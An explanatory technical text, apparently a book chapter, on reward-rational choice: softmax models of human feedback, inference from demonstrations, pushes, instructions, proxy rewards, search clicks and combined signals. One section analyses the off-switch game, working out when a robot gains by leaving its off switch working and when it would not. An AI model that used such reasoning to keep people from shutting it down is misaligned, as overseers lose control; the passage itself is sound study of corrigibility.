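The option set, C, contains the alternatives. It is explicit when a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, but implicit when someone demonstrates a task, because the demonstrator isn't shown any options. The learner then assumes that the demonstrator chose from all the trajectories they could have demonstrated.

A reward function r assigns numbers to trajectories, but people also communicate through words, pushes and switches, which have no reward of their own. The grounding function ψ therefore maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. For example, it might map the instruction "Do not go over the water" to a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that comply with it. In comparisons and demonstrations the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged.

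The third ingredient is Boltzmann-rational choice, which applies the softmax rule to the grounded options. Let R(c) be the average reward of the trajectories that ψ assigns to option c. The probability that the person chooses c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · R(c*)) / Σ exp(β · R(c)),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. If ψ assigns a single trajectory to each option, R(c) is just r(ψ(c)). Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a reward-rational choice if, given a grounding function, this formula can describe it as a choice from some option set.

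An instruction's score depends only on the average reward of the trajectories it could lead to. An instruction equally likely to lead to a trajectory worth 3 or one worth 5 gets the same score as an instruction that guarantees 4, though a cautious person might prefer the guarantee.

In a variant of the formula, each option maps to a single action, and the learner scores each action by its long-run value Q*. Ramachandran and Amir used this version for demonstrations.

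### From a choice to a belief

The learner applies Bayes' rule as in the "jaguar" search, with trajectories in place of pages. When each option has a single trajectory,

P(r | c*) = (1/Z) · [exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))] · P(r).

P(r) is the learner's belief before the choice, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

As β approaches infinity, the formula gives all the probability to the options with the highest reward. A choice then becomes a set of inequalities:

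r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C.

Ng and Russell's conditions for a perfect expert have this form, and so do the preferences that Joachims extracted from clicks before he added slack. A single mistaken choice then makes the learner permanently discard the true reward function. With a finite β, later correct choices can undo the mistake. Suppose β is 3 and the learner is comparing the true reward function, which scores option A 1 higher than option B, with one that reverses those scores. If the person mistakenly chooses B, the odds in favour of the true function fall by a factor of about 20. Choosing A the next time restores them.

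### What a demonstration rules out

Jeon and colleagues compare types of feedback in the room with the rug. Let g be the weight on reaching the goal, u the weight on crossing the rug and d the weight on dirtying it. Suppose the robot can follow one of four paths:

| Path | Reward |
|---|---|
| Around the rug to the goal | g |
| Across the rug to the goal, leaving it clean | g + u |
| Past the rug to the goal, dirtying its edge | g + d |
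| Staying at the start | 0 |

If the robot asks someone to compare the first two paths and they prefer the one around the rug, then g ≥ g + u, so u can't be positive. This removes half of the possible weights. The comparison gives no information about g, because both paths reach the goal and g cancels.

If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner compares it with all three alternatives, which gives the inequalities u ≤ 0, d ≤ 0 and g ≥ 0. If every combination of signs was equally likely beforehand, the comparison leaves half of them and the demonstration leaves an eighth.

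Noisy choice gives a similar result. Take β = 1, u = −2 and d = −1, and suppose the learner doesn't know whether g is 5 or −5. The person's answer to the comparison has a probability of 0.88 in both cases, so the learner's belief about g doesn't change. The demonstration has a probability of 0.66 if g is 5 and 0.007 if g is −5, so it raises the odds that the person wants the robot to reach the goal by a factor of about 99.

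A demonstration rules out at least as much as any single comparison that the demonstrated path wins, but a comparison between two other paths can add information. The person avoided both crossing the rug and dirtying it, so this demonstration doesn't reveal whether crossing it is worse, but asking them to compare the second and third paths would.

### Deriving the softmax rule

The maximum-entropy argument mentioned earlier starts from Simon's idea of settling for good enough and takes a few lines of algebra. Let ε be the amount by which the person's average reward falls short of the best available.

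Write p(c) for the probability of each option and r(c) for its reward. The aim is to find the probabilities with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), that satisfy two constraints:

Σ p(c) = 1 and Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − ε.

The standard method is to give each constraint a multiplier, here λ and β, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β r(c) = 0, and therefore p(c) = exp(λ − 1) · exp(β r(c)).

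The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option, and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 fixes its value. This gives the softmax rule, where β is the multiplier on the reward constraint. Average reward rises with β, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β.

If there are two options, worth 1 and 0, the average shortfall is simply the probability of choosing the worse one:

ε = 1 / (1 + exp(β)), and therefore β = log((1 − ε) / ε).

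This gives the values quoted earlier, an ε of 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 3. An ε above 0.5 makes β negative.

Entropy makes no difference in this example, because only one pair of probabilities produces each average shortfall. It matters once there is a third option. Suppose the options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average shortfall is 0.25. The person might pick the best option half the time and the middle one half the time, or the best three-quarters of the time and the worst otherwise. Of all the patterns with this shortfall, the one with the greatest entropy is softmax with β = 1.67, which gives the three options probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

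### What the derivation assumes about people

Satisficing, Simon's term for settling for good enough, fits the first of those patterns best. Someone who takes the first option they find worth at least 0.5 might well split their choices between the top two. They would never pick the worst option, whereas softmax gives it a probability of 11.6%. Jeon and colleagues describe satisficing as equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, but their derivation replaces Simon's threshold with an average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists satisficing among the behaviours that noisy-rational models fail to capture, along with loss aversion, framing effects and misjudged probabilities. The last three are systematic errors, and the average shortfall measures only how much people lose through them, not the direction of the errors.

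The derivation also assumes an observer who already knows the rewards, the options and the average shortfall, but a learner is still trying to find out the rewards. The learner also normally uses the same β for every candidate reward function, whereas a fixed ε would imply a different β for each.

The same problem arises when the number of options changes. Suppose one option is worth 1 and ten are worth 0. A person with β = 1 falls short by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.27 when there were two options. To keep the shortfall at 0.27, β would have to rise to 3.3. The derivation doesn't settle whether people facing more options keep the same β, the same ε or neither, so researchers would have to observe them to find out.

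The formula also assumes that people already know how rewarding each option is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes people who can't reliably pick the best option, not people who are still learning what the options are worth. The paper models a learner as someone whose estimate of the rewards approaches the truth over time.

Softmax can also be derived without entropy. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from two conditions: better options are more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their rewards. Call this ratio f(x) for a difference of x. If A is better than B by x, and B is better than C by y, then multiplying the ratio of A to B by the ratio of B to C must give the ratio of A to C:

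f(x) · f(y) = f(x + y).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, so f(x) = exp(βx) for some positive β. With two options there is no third ratio to check, and many other curves would satisfy the conditions. The conditions therefore don't settle the curve for the paired comparisons that developers commonly use to train language-model assistants. Pitis also offers the conditions as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, which is a separate question from how people choose.

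### Options that nobody listed

When the option set is implicit, the learner benefits from a search the person has already done. A Pittsburgh taxi driver knows the city, so the route they take is evidence about all the routes they rejected, even though nobody could show them every possible route and ask for a ranking. If researchers asked for comparisons instead, the researchers would have to think of good routes themselves.

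The drawback, as Jeon and colleagues note, is that the learner can't observe an implicit set and may assume the wrong one. In the carpet room, one walk on the tiles is about six times as likely if the carpet penalty is 3 as if it is 0, but only if the person considered crossing the carpet. If a sofa hid that path from them, they would have taken the tiles whatever they thought of the carpet, so the walk is no evidence about the penalty. A learner that assumes they considered both paths will still infer that they prefer to avoid the carpet.

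The learner also has to decide what counts as a separate option. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. A learner inferring rewards from a person's choices could instead undervalue the paraphrases. Suppose the person treats the paraphrases as one option, likes it as much as the distinct response, and picks each half the time. If the 50% for the paraphrases is split evenly, each gets 5% of the choices. A learner that counts eleven options and assumes β = 1 will then infer that the distinct response has a reward 2.3 higher than each paraphrase.

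McFadden's nested logit model handles this by grouping similar options and modelling the choice between groups separately from the choice within each one, but someone still has to choose the groups. For a robot arm that moves continuously, there isn't even a natural way to count trajectories, so the modeller has to decide how much weight to give each region of possible movements before taking rewards into account.

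### Can the formalism be wrong?

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Jeon and colleagues how well their choice formula fits people's behaviour in experiments, since all the inferences depend on it. Another suggested that a framework arguably can't be tested, because its purpose is to help people organise what they know. According to the meta-review, some reviewers at first wondered whether the paper was more of a literature review. They changed their minds because the framework made existing methods easier to compare and revealed an overlooked source of information, the type of feedback a person chooses to give.

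A modeller who can pick any reward function can make the formula fit any pattern of choices from a single set of options, as long as each option is sometimes chosen. Suppose someone picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. With β = 1, setting each option's reward to the logarithm of its share reproduces these percentages exactly. The same method works for any other nonzero percentages, so the fit isn't evidence that the person chooses according to the formula.

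Choice data can't show whether β is positive, because reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A person who reliably gets what they want therefore makes the same choices as one who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that behaviour can't reveal a reward function without assumptions about how the person plans. It is reasonable to assume that people tend to choose what they want, but that assumption has to be built into the learner.

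Economists have had a similar debate about quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in which players choose noisily and allow for each other's noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) that the model can match any pattern of play in any one game, even when the payoffs are known, if researchers have enough freedom to choose the form of the noise, so a good fit is then uninformative. The softmax version is much easier to refute because it fixes the form of the noise and leaves only β free. With options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, the square of the middle option's probability must equal the product of the other two. The person who splits their choices evenly between the top two breaks this rule, because the square is 0.25 and the product is 0.

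When the rewards are unknown, researchers can test the formula by changing the option set. If the person who chose A, B and C in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 can no longer have C, softmax predicts that they will pick A 62.5% of the time. If they pick it only half the time, no reward function fits both sets of choices at any value of β. Corrêa and Sankagiri (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tested this property on data in which people chose the item most similar to a target. They found significant violations, about as large in randomly generated option sets as in sets designed to provoke them. Judging similarity differs from choosing what one wants, but the result suggests that violations also occur outside contrived cases like the repainted buses.

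Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, ran a more direct test with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's goal is clear, so the researchers could treat the reward function as known. They used softmax over trajectories to predict each player's next action, and it did no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. Players kept repeating the same inefficient moves. Once the reward is known, this model treats each such move as an independent random error, so earlier moves don't improve its predictions of later ones.

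Laidlaw and Dragan kept the exponential formula but applied it to choices between whole policies instead of trajectories. Someone who has walked a longer route to work four days in a row has probably adopted a policy of going that way, so the new model predicts that they will take it again on the fifth day. In Overcooked, the model predicted players' actions nearly as well as a program trained to copy human play from other recordings.

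This result counts strongly against softmax over trajectories, at least in that game. It doesn't refute reward-rational choice, because the better model also describes behaviour as a Boltzmann-rational choice, but from a different option set. After any failure, a modeller can look for another option set, grounding function or β. The general formalism is therefore closer to a notation than to a theory of behaviour. It becomes a testable theory when a researcher fixes all three before looking at the data.

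The notation is still useful for setting up such tests. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used the same softmax formula to compare two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

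regret = V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the reward still to come if everything goes as well as possible from that point.

Suppose a robot is 4 steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows it taking 2 steps towards the goal and another shows 2 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual account predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 for the second, so with β = 1 the regret account predicts that people will prefer the first 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-based navigation task and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. The reward functions learned using the regret account also led to better behaviour.

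Jeon and colleagues mostly propose such models without testing them on people. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they suggested treating a correction as a preference for the corrected trajectory over the original, but did not evaluate this approach.

More realistic models may be harder to test. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that researchers usually treat β as one fixed number for all feedback, and proposes adjusting it to reflect how trustworthy each judgement is likely to be. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, want models that vary with the person, the context and time. But every added parameter makes it easier for a model to fit whatever people do, so researchers need to set the parameters from separate evidence or check the model's predictions on new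 choices.

Jeon and colleagues expect their formalism to cover many types of feedback but not all. They also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. Even with a correct model, it is unclear whose preferences the robot should learn. Adapting to users takes control away from designers, which may be fine for a robot in the home but not for a self-driving car, where designers may need to impose fixed safety constraints. Most systems also affect several groups of people, and Jeon and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to combine these groups' preferences ethically.

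## Corrections, shutdowns, instructions and clicks as choices

Jeon and colleagues apply their recipe, an option set plus a grounding function, to several kinds of behaviour that don't look like choices between trajectories:

| Behaviour | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
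| Switching a robot off | Off, or leaving it on | Off: its path so far, then standing still. On: its whole planned path |
| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that comply, equally likely |
| Writing a reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training when it follows that function |
| Praising or punishing | Praise or punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected it to do |
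| Leaving a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | All past behaviour that leads to that state, equally likely |

Some of these entries differ from the methods in the original papers, and the differences can change what the learner infers.

### Pushing a robot's arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug 40 cm above a table when someone pushes the arm down by 12 cm. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance. The arm gives way but returns to its old path when the person lets go, so they have to keep pushing to keep it lower. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

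The person moved the arm at only one point, so the learner has to infer the rest of the intended path. It keeps both ends fixed and spreads the change smoothly between them. For a path with five points, one way of smoothing gives heights of 40, 34, 28, 34 and 40 cm. Under the recipe, the push means that the person preferred this path to the paths that other pushes would have produced. All of these paths end at the second shelf, so the push doesn't show whether the person wants the mug delivered there.

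Bajcsy and colleagues' own model differs from the recipe because it includes the effort of pushing. Write ξ_R for the planned path, ξ_H for the bent one and Φ for a path's feature totals. Then

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

Without the penalty λ, a 12 cm push would suggest that the person didn't want the mug much lower, since they could have pushed harder. With it, they may have stopped because pushing is tiring. The method also keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every reward function. After some approximations, the update is

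new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where α sets the size of the step. The bent path is lower by 24 cm in total, so the weight on height falls by 24α. The calculation is quick enough for the robot to replan the rest of the task while it is still under way.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. Their three tasks were to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table and keep the cup away from a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time from people, and performed the tasks better, than an arm that gave way when pushed and then returned to its old path. People also rated how well the robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other. They didn't find the learning arm any more predictable.

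The researchers had shown participants the path they wanted, so the experiment tested whether people can convey a given objective by pushing the robot, not whether the robot can learn what people themselves want. The robot also considered only two features in each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had few ways to misinterpret a push.

A robot with more features can learn things the person never meant to teach. Someone who pushes a cup down may tilt it by accident, and the update will then favour tilted cups. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues found that noisy pushes caused this in some settings. They restricted each update to the one feature the person was most likely trying to correct. This suits people who correct one thing at a time, but if a push was meant both to lower the cup and to straighten it, the robot would learn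 only one of the two. Successive pushes may also be related, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method for interpreting them together.

### Switching a robot off

Suppose a robot is about to do something that is worth either −2 or +1 to the person watching, and stopping is worth 0. The robot initially thinks the two values equally likely. At β = 1, the person switches it off with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 if continuing is worth −2, and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 if continuing is worth +1. After a shutdown, the robot's belief in −2 therefore rises from 0.50 to

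0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

At β = 3, switching the robot off raises the belief in −2 to 0.95. If the person leaves the robot on, the belief in −2 falls to 0.14 at β = 1. The inference from leaving it on is sound only if the person is watching and knows roughly what the robot will do next. If they have left the room, they haven't chosen to leave it on, and the belief should stay at 0.50.

The recipe compares two trajectories that are identical up to the moment of the shutdown. Whatever the robot has already done adds the same reward to both, so it cancels, and the learner attributes the shutdown entirely to what the robot was about to do. This is correct when the person sees a disaster coming. But if they react a second late, after the robot has knocked over a glass, the learner will wrongly lower its estimate of the reward for the harmless movement that was to follow.

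Jeon and colleagues had to work out this use of shutdowns themselves. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had introduced the choice to find out something else, namely when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot in that paper can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide.

In the example, the robot's acting immediately is worth −0.5 on average and its switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 if the person never makes mistakes, because the robot then acts only when acting is worth +1. Waiting is worth 0.25 if the person's β is 1, and −0.25 if they press the switch at random. The robot should therefore wait for a reasonably reliable person but not for a random one. If the robot were already certain that acting was worth +1, waiting for someone who might stop it by mistake could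 only make things worse. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In that paper, β has the opposite meaning from the one used here, so 0 stands for a perfectly rational person.

### What else the person could have said

A robot can obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Their recipe accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given.

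Suppose the robot can walk around a pond to a flag, wade through the pond to the flag, or stay where it is. If the person wants it to reach the flag dry, these options are worth 2, −2 and 0. If they want it to stay put, the options are worth 0, −2 and 2. The instruction allows walking around and staying still, which have an average value of 1 in both cases, so the average alone gives the learner no reason to favour either reward function.

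But the person could also have said "Stay there" or "Go to the flag". If they want the robot to reach the flag, both of these average 0, since the second would allow it to wade. If they want it to stay put, the averages are 2 and −1. At β = 1, the probability of the water instruction is

e / (e + 1 + 1) = 0.58 if they want it to reach the flag, and

e / (e + e² + e⁻¹) = 0.26 if they want it to stay put.

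The learner's belief that the person wants the robot to reach the flag rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The numerator is the same in both cases, so the whole change comes from the other things the person could have said but didn't.

Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Jeon and colleagues treat their version as equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model, and cite work in which robots performed better when they interpreted instructions this way. The result depends on which other instructions the learner considers and on the assumption that all compliant trajectories are equally likely. Most trajectories that stay out of a pond wander aimlessly, which could lower the average reward of a sensible instruction to avoid it. Jeon and colleagues allow other distributions, but someone must choose which to use. The robot must also learn which trajectories comply with a sentence,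 a long-standing problem called language grounding, from which Jeon and colleagues took the term "grounding".

### A reward function as evidence

Engineers usually treat the reward function they write as a definition of the robot's task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and compare this with the pragmatic interpretation of language. The designer's choice, called a proxy reward, probably led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If w̃ is the proxy's list of weights and w* the true list, their model is

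P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average of w* · φ(ξ)),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, and the average is over the trajectories that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w̃.

Suppose a designer writes a proxy reward for a robot, tests it on a map of grass and dirt, and forgets that the robot might meet lava. Because no path in training crosses lava, the designer would have been equally likely to choose this proxy whether the true weight on lava was −10 or +10. The learner's belief about lava therefore doesn't change. A robot that took the proxy literally would treat the missing penalty as a weight of zero.

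Here the recipe matches the original model. The calculation is hard because the denominator covers every reward function the designer might have written, and the learner has to work out what the robot would do under each. One approximation is to treat the designer as having demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour β times, then apply Ziebart and colleagues' method to those demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot using inverse reward design crossed lava substantially less often than one that took the proxy literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the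 classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. For the robot using inverse reward design, inference became harder because the behaviour it learned from now depended on the labels and not directly on the sensor readings.

The robot avoided the lava because it was uncertain about the lava's reward and also planned for the worst reward function in a sample from its beliefs. If it had planned for the average, as Ramachandran and Amir recommended for a program that can't ask questions, equal chances of −10 and +10 would have cancelled out and it might have walked across. The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. The experiment used proxies that the researchers generated, so it doesn't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the model assumes.

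### Praise and punishment

The obvious way to use praise and punishment is to treat them as rewards of +1 and −1. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people instead praised or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. In the recipe, the person compares what the robot did with what they expected:

P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(done) − r(expected)))).

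Suppose a robot fetches a cup in a way worth 3 to a person. If the person expected 1, they praise the robot with probability 0.88 at β = 1. After a month of better service they expect 5, and the probability falls to 0.12. Only the person's expectations have changed, but a learner that took the signals literally might conclude that their wishes had changed.

The learner usually can't observe the person's expectations, so it has to estimate them along with the reward. The model also leaves out the option of giving no feedback. Under the model, a robot that does exactly what the person expects gets praise half the time and punishment the other half, although most people would probably say nothing.

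### The state of a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences without observing any behaviour. A room that people live in already reflects what they want. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in a busy passage, the people who use the passage have probably been taking care to avoid the vase.

To find the probability of a state, Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of every past that could have led to it. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those pasts and then apply softmax to the possible states. Suppose someone can leave a room tidy by one sensible route with a reward of 3 or by nine pointless ones with a reward of −3 each, and can leave it untidy by a single route with a reward of 0. At β = 1, Shah and colleagues' method gives a tidy room a probability of 0.95, nearly all of it from the sensible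 route. Jeon and colleagues' method gives 0.08, because the ten tidy routes have an average reward of −2.4. Shah and colleagues' method is more plausible here, since people don't decide on the state of a room and then pick a random way of bringing it about.

Shah and colleagues tried their method in small simulated worlds. In one, a person, Alice, had crossed a room without breaking a vase. She then told the robot to go to a purple door but forgot to mention the vase. The robot inferred a penalty for broken vases and went around the vase. In another, the robot had no instructions but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and picked more. Robots using two rival methods that penalise changes to the surroundings also left the vase intact, but they picked no apples.

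The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She had never had to avoid it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and so it avoided the vase too.

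The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too long, the unbroken vase becomes stronger evidence that she wants it intact, but collecting only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she hardly cares about apples. In these tests the robot knew exactly how its world worked and had a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a version that learns its features and simulates backwards from the state it observes. The paper acknowledges that some preferences would remain hard to infer, because a messy room may only mean that its owner was too busy to clean it.

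### Deriving preferences from a click

A search result that nobody looked at is like the vase that Alice never came near. Jeon and colleagues don't discuss clicks on search results, so what follows is an extension of their recipe and not part of their paper. The options are the results the user examined, plus leaving the page. Each link stands for the page that the user expects to find behind it, judging by its title, address and extract. If r(i) is the reward of the page expected behind link i, then

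P(click on i) = exp(β · r(i)) / [exp(β · r(leave)) + Σ exp(β · r(j))],

where the sum runs over every examined result j, including i.

As β approaches infinity, a click on link i implies that r(i) ≥ r(j) for every examined result j and that r(i) ≥ r(leave). Suppose the user reads down the list and clicks link 3 without looking further. The user could have clicked link 1, 2 or 3 or left, so the learner infers that link 3 looked better than links 1 and 2. This is the rule "clicked beats skipped above". If the user instead clicks link 1 without looking further, the click shows only that link 1 looked better than leaving, so the rule infers no preference between results.

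Joachims and colleagues' 2007 article had already described clicks as choices among the available options, citing the economic theory of revealed preference. It also cited evidence that people often act before evaluating every option. Someone who clicks the first link that looks good enough produces the same preferences as someone who compares all the links, because the skipped links fell below their standard and the clicked one met it. The rule's agreement with human judges therefore doesn't show that people compare all the links they have seen and choose the best.

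If the learner includes results the user never saw, it infers preferences that don't exist. Suppose two results are both worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. Half of users look at both results, and the other half look only at the first. At β = 1, 58% of all users click the first result, 21% click the second and 21% leave. A learner that assumes everyone saw both will correctly infer that the first result is worth 1, but it will infer that the second is worth 0 because users clicked it no more often than they left.

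With ten results, this error could affect most of the list. In the 2005 eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues found that students who clicked the first result had already looked at the third in 30.2% of cases and the sixth in only 4.3%. The learner therefore has to average over the sets of results the user might have seen, using estimates of how often people look at each position.

### Adding trust in the ranking

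Even a correct option set doesn't account for users who expect the top result to be better because the search engine put it there. The model can include a trust term t(k) for each rank k and replace r(i) with r(i) + t(k). If a user who has seen links 1 and 2 clicks link 1, the learner can infer only that

r(1) ≥ r(2) − [t(1) − t(2)].

Link 2 may therefore have looked better on its own merits. If the user clicks link 3 and skips link 1, then

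r(3) ≥ r(1) + [t(1) − t(3)].

Link 3 must have looked good enough to overcome the trust in link 1, so the preference for link 3 holds even if the learner ignores trust. Preferences that agree with the displayed order might not hold if the learner ignores trust.

The eye-tracking study gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. When judges considered the top two links equally good, students clicked only the first in 20 cases and only the second in 4. If they had seen both each time, the ratio of 5 to 1 would imply that β[t(1) − t(2)] = log 5, or about 1.6. At β = 1, the second link would have had to look better by 1.6 to get as many clicks as the first. This estimate is probably too high, because some students hadn't looked at the second link, and 24 clicks are too few for a precise one.

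Users may be quite reasonable to trust the ranking, since a good search engine's ordering is evidence about the pages. In the recipe, this trust is part of what the user expects to find behind a link. The learner still has to separate this trust from the rest of the reward. Otherwise it will treat the engine's earlier ranking as new evidence that the top page is good.

### Several clicks in order

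People often click more than one result. One interpretation is that they open the best result first, then the best of those left, and so on. In *IncVNM*, Wei and Liu (2026) build a recommender system on this assumption. The system is for products with uncertain outcomes, such as stocks, and learns each user's attitude to risk from the order of their clicks.

Their basic rule ranks each clicked product above the next one clicked, and the last one clicked above every product the user didn't click. If someone clicks links 1, 3 and 7 of ten search results, in that order, the rule ranks 1 above 3, 3 above 7, and 7 above 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The comparisons with 8, 9 and 10 are unreliable unless the user looked at the whole list.

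If successive clicks are treated as successive best picks, each clicked link is preferred to those clicked later. This is the opposite of "clicked beats clicked earlier", one of the rules in the eye-tracking study, so the same data can test both. In the first phase, the judges preferred the later click in 67.2% of the pairs on which they had a preference, so the best-pick interpretation would have been right in only 32.8%. In the second phase, it would have been right in 53.1%, or 35.7% when the judges assessed the pages themselves.

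When the researchers reversed Google's results, about 71% of the interpretation's preferences were correct, compared with 25% for the normal ranking in the same phase. Students may have looked through more of the list before their first click when the results were poor, which would make that click more like a choice of the best result. With a good list, people may click a promising link before looking at many others, as most people did in another eye-tracking study cited in the 2007 article. But there were so few pairs of clicks to compare that neither reading of click order is well established.

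Treating each click as a separate choice explains why the order of clicks can mean different things. If a user clicks link 1 and then link 3, the first click is evidence that link 1 looked better than link 3 only if the user had already seen link 3. The second click shows that link 3 then looked better than leaving or opening any other unopened link the user had seen. It doesn't show whether link 3 is better than link 1, because the user might have been disappointed with the first page, or satisfied with it but wanting another.

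Wei and Liu tested their system on a simulated investor choosing among 463 stocks, eight at a time. The system beat four other methods, even when the researchers randomly swapped, added or removed a click in half of the sequences. Apart from those changes, the simulated investor followed the assumption about order and considered all eight stocks every time. The test shows that the system can tolerate random mistakes, but it didn't cover people who consistently depart from the assumption because they click as they read or return when a page disappoints them.

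## Combining several kinds of feedback

Over a week, the owner of a household robot might demonstrate a task, push the robot's arm and switch the robot off. All three signals are evidence about the same reward function. Jeon and colleagues combine such signals by multiplying their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π [exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c)))].

The product runs over the n signals, and each sum runs over the options for one signal. Every signal has its own option set, grounding function and β.

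Suppose a robot in the carpet room thinks the carpet penalty w is equally likely to be 0 or 3. At β = 1, a person demonstrating a walk on the tiles is about six times as likely if w is 3, as calculated earlier. Later the robot sets off across the carpet on a two-step errand worth 3, and the person switches it off. Continuing is worth 1 if w is 0 and −2 if w is 3, so the shutdown is 3.3 times as likely if w is 3. Together the two signals multiply the odds that w is 3 by about 20, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.95. The order of the signals doesn't matter, and the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a shutdown.

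Multiplying the likelihoods of the signals is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent given the reward function, meaning that once we know what the person wants, one signal doesn't help us predict another. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the robot's wheels are muddy. They may push the robot off the carpet and later switch it off because of the same mistake, and the product will count that mistake twice.

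If the learner assumes that the person never errs, multiplying the likelihoods eliminates every reward function that violates any signal's inequalities. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with the robot arm whose designer tuned its weights in two training environments. They start with 1,371 possible weightings. The designer's choice rules out some of them but leaves many that would fail in two other environments. The robot then shows an inefficient path that stays too close to the table, and the person improves it. Finally, the person picks the more efficient of two paths. Every weighting that remains after all three signals produces the right path in all four environments. The researchers derived the person's answers from known weights, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it would work with real people.

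### Choosing what to ask next

A robot that can ask for feedback should request the kind it expects to learn most from. Jeon and colleagues measure this by expected information gain, the average value of

log [P(answer | r) / P(answer)],

where P(answer) is the answer's probability averaged over the robot's current beliefs about the reward. If every candidate reward function predicts the same answers, the gain is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and it takes 1 bit to settle which of two equally likely reward functions is right.

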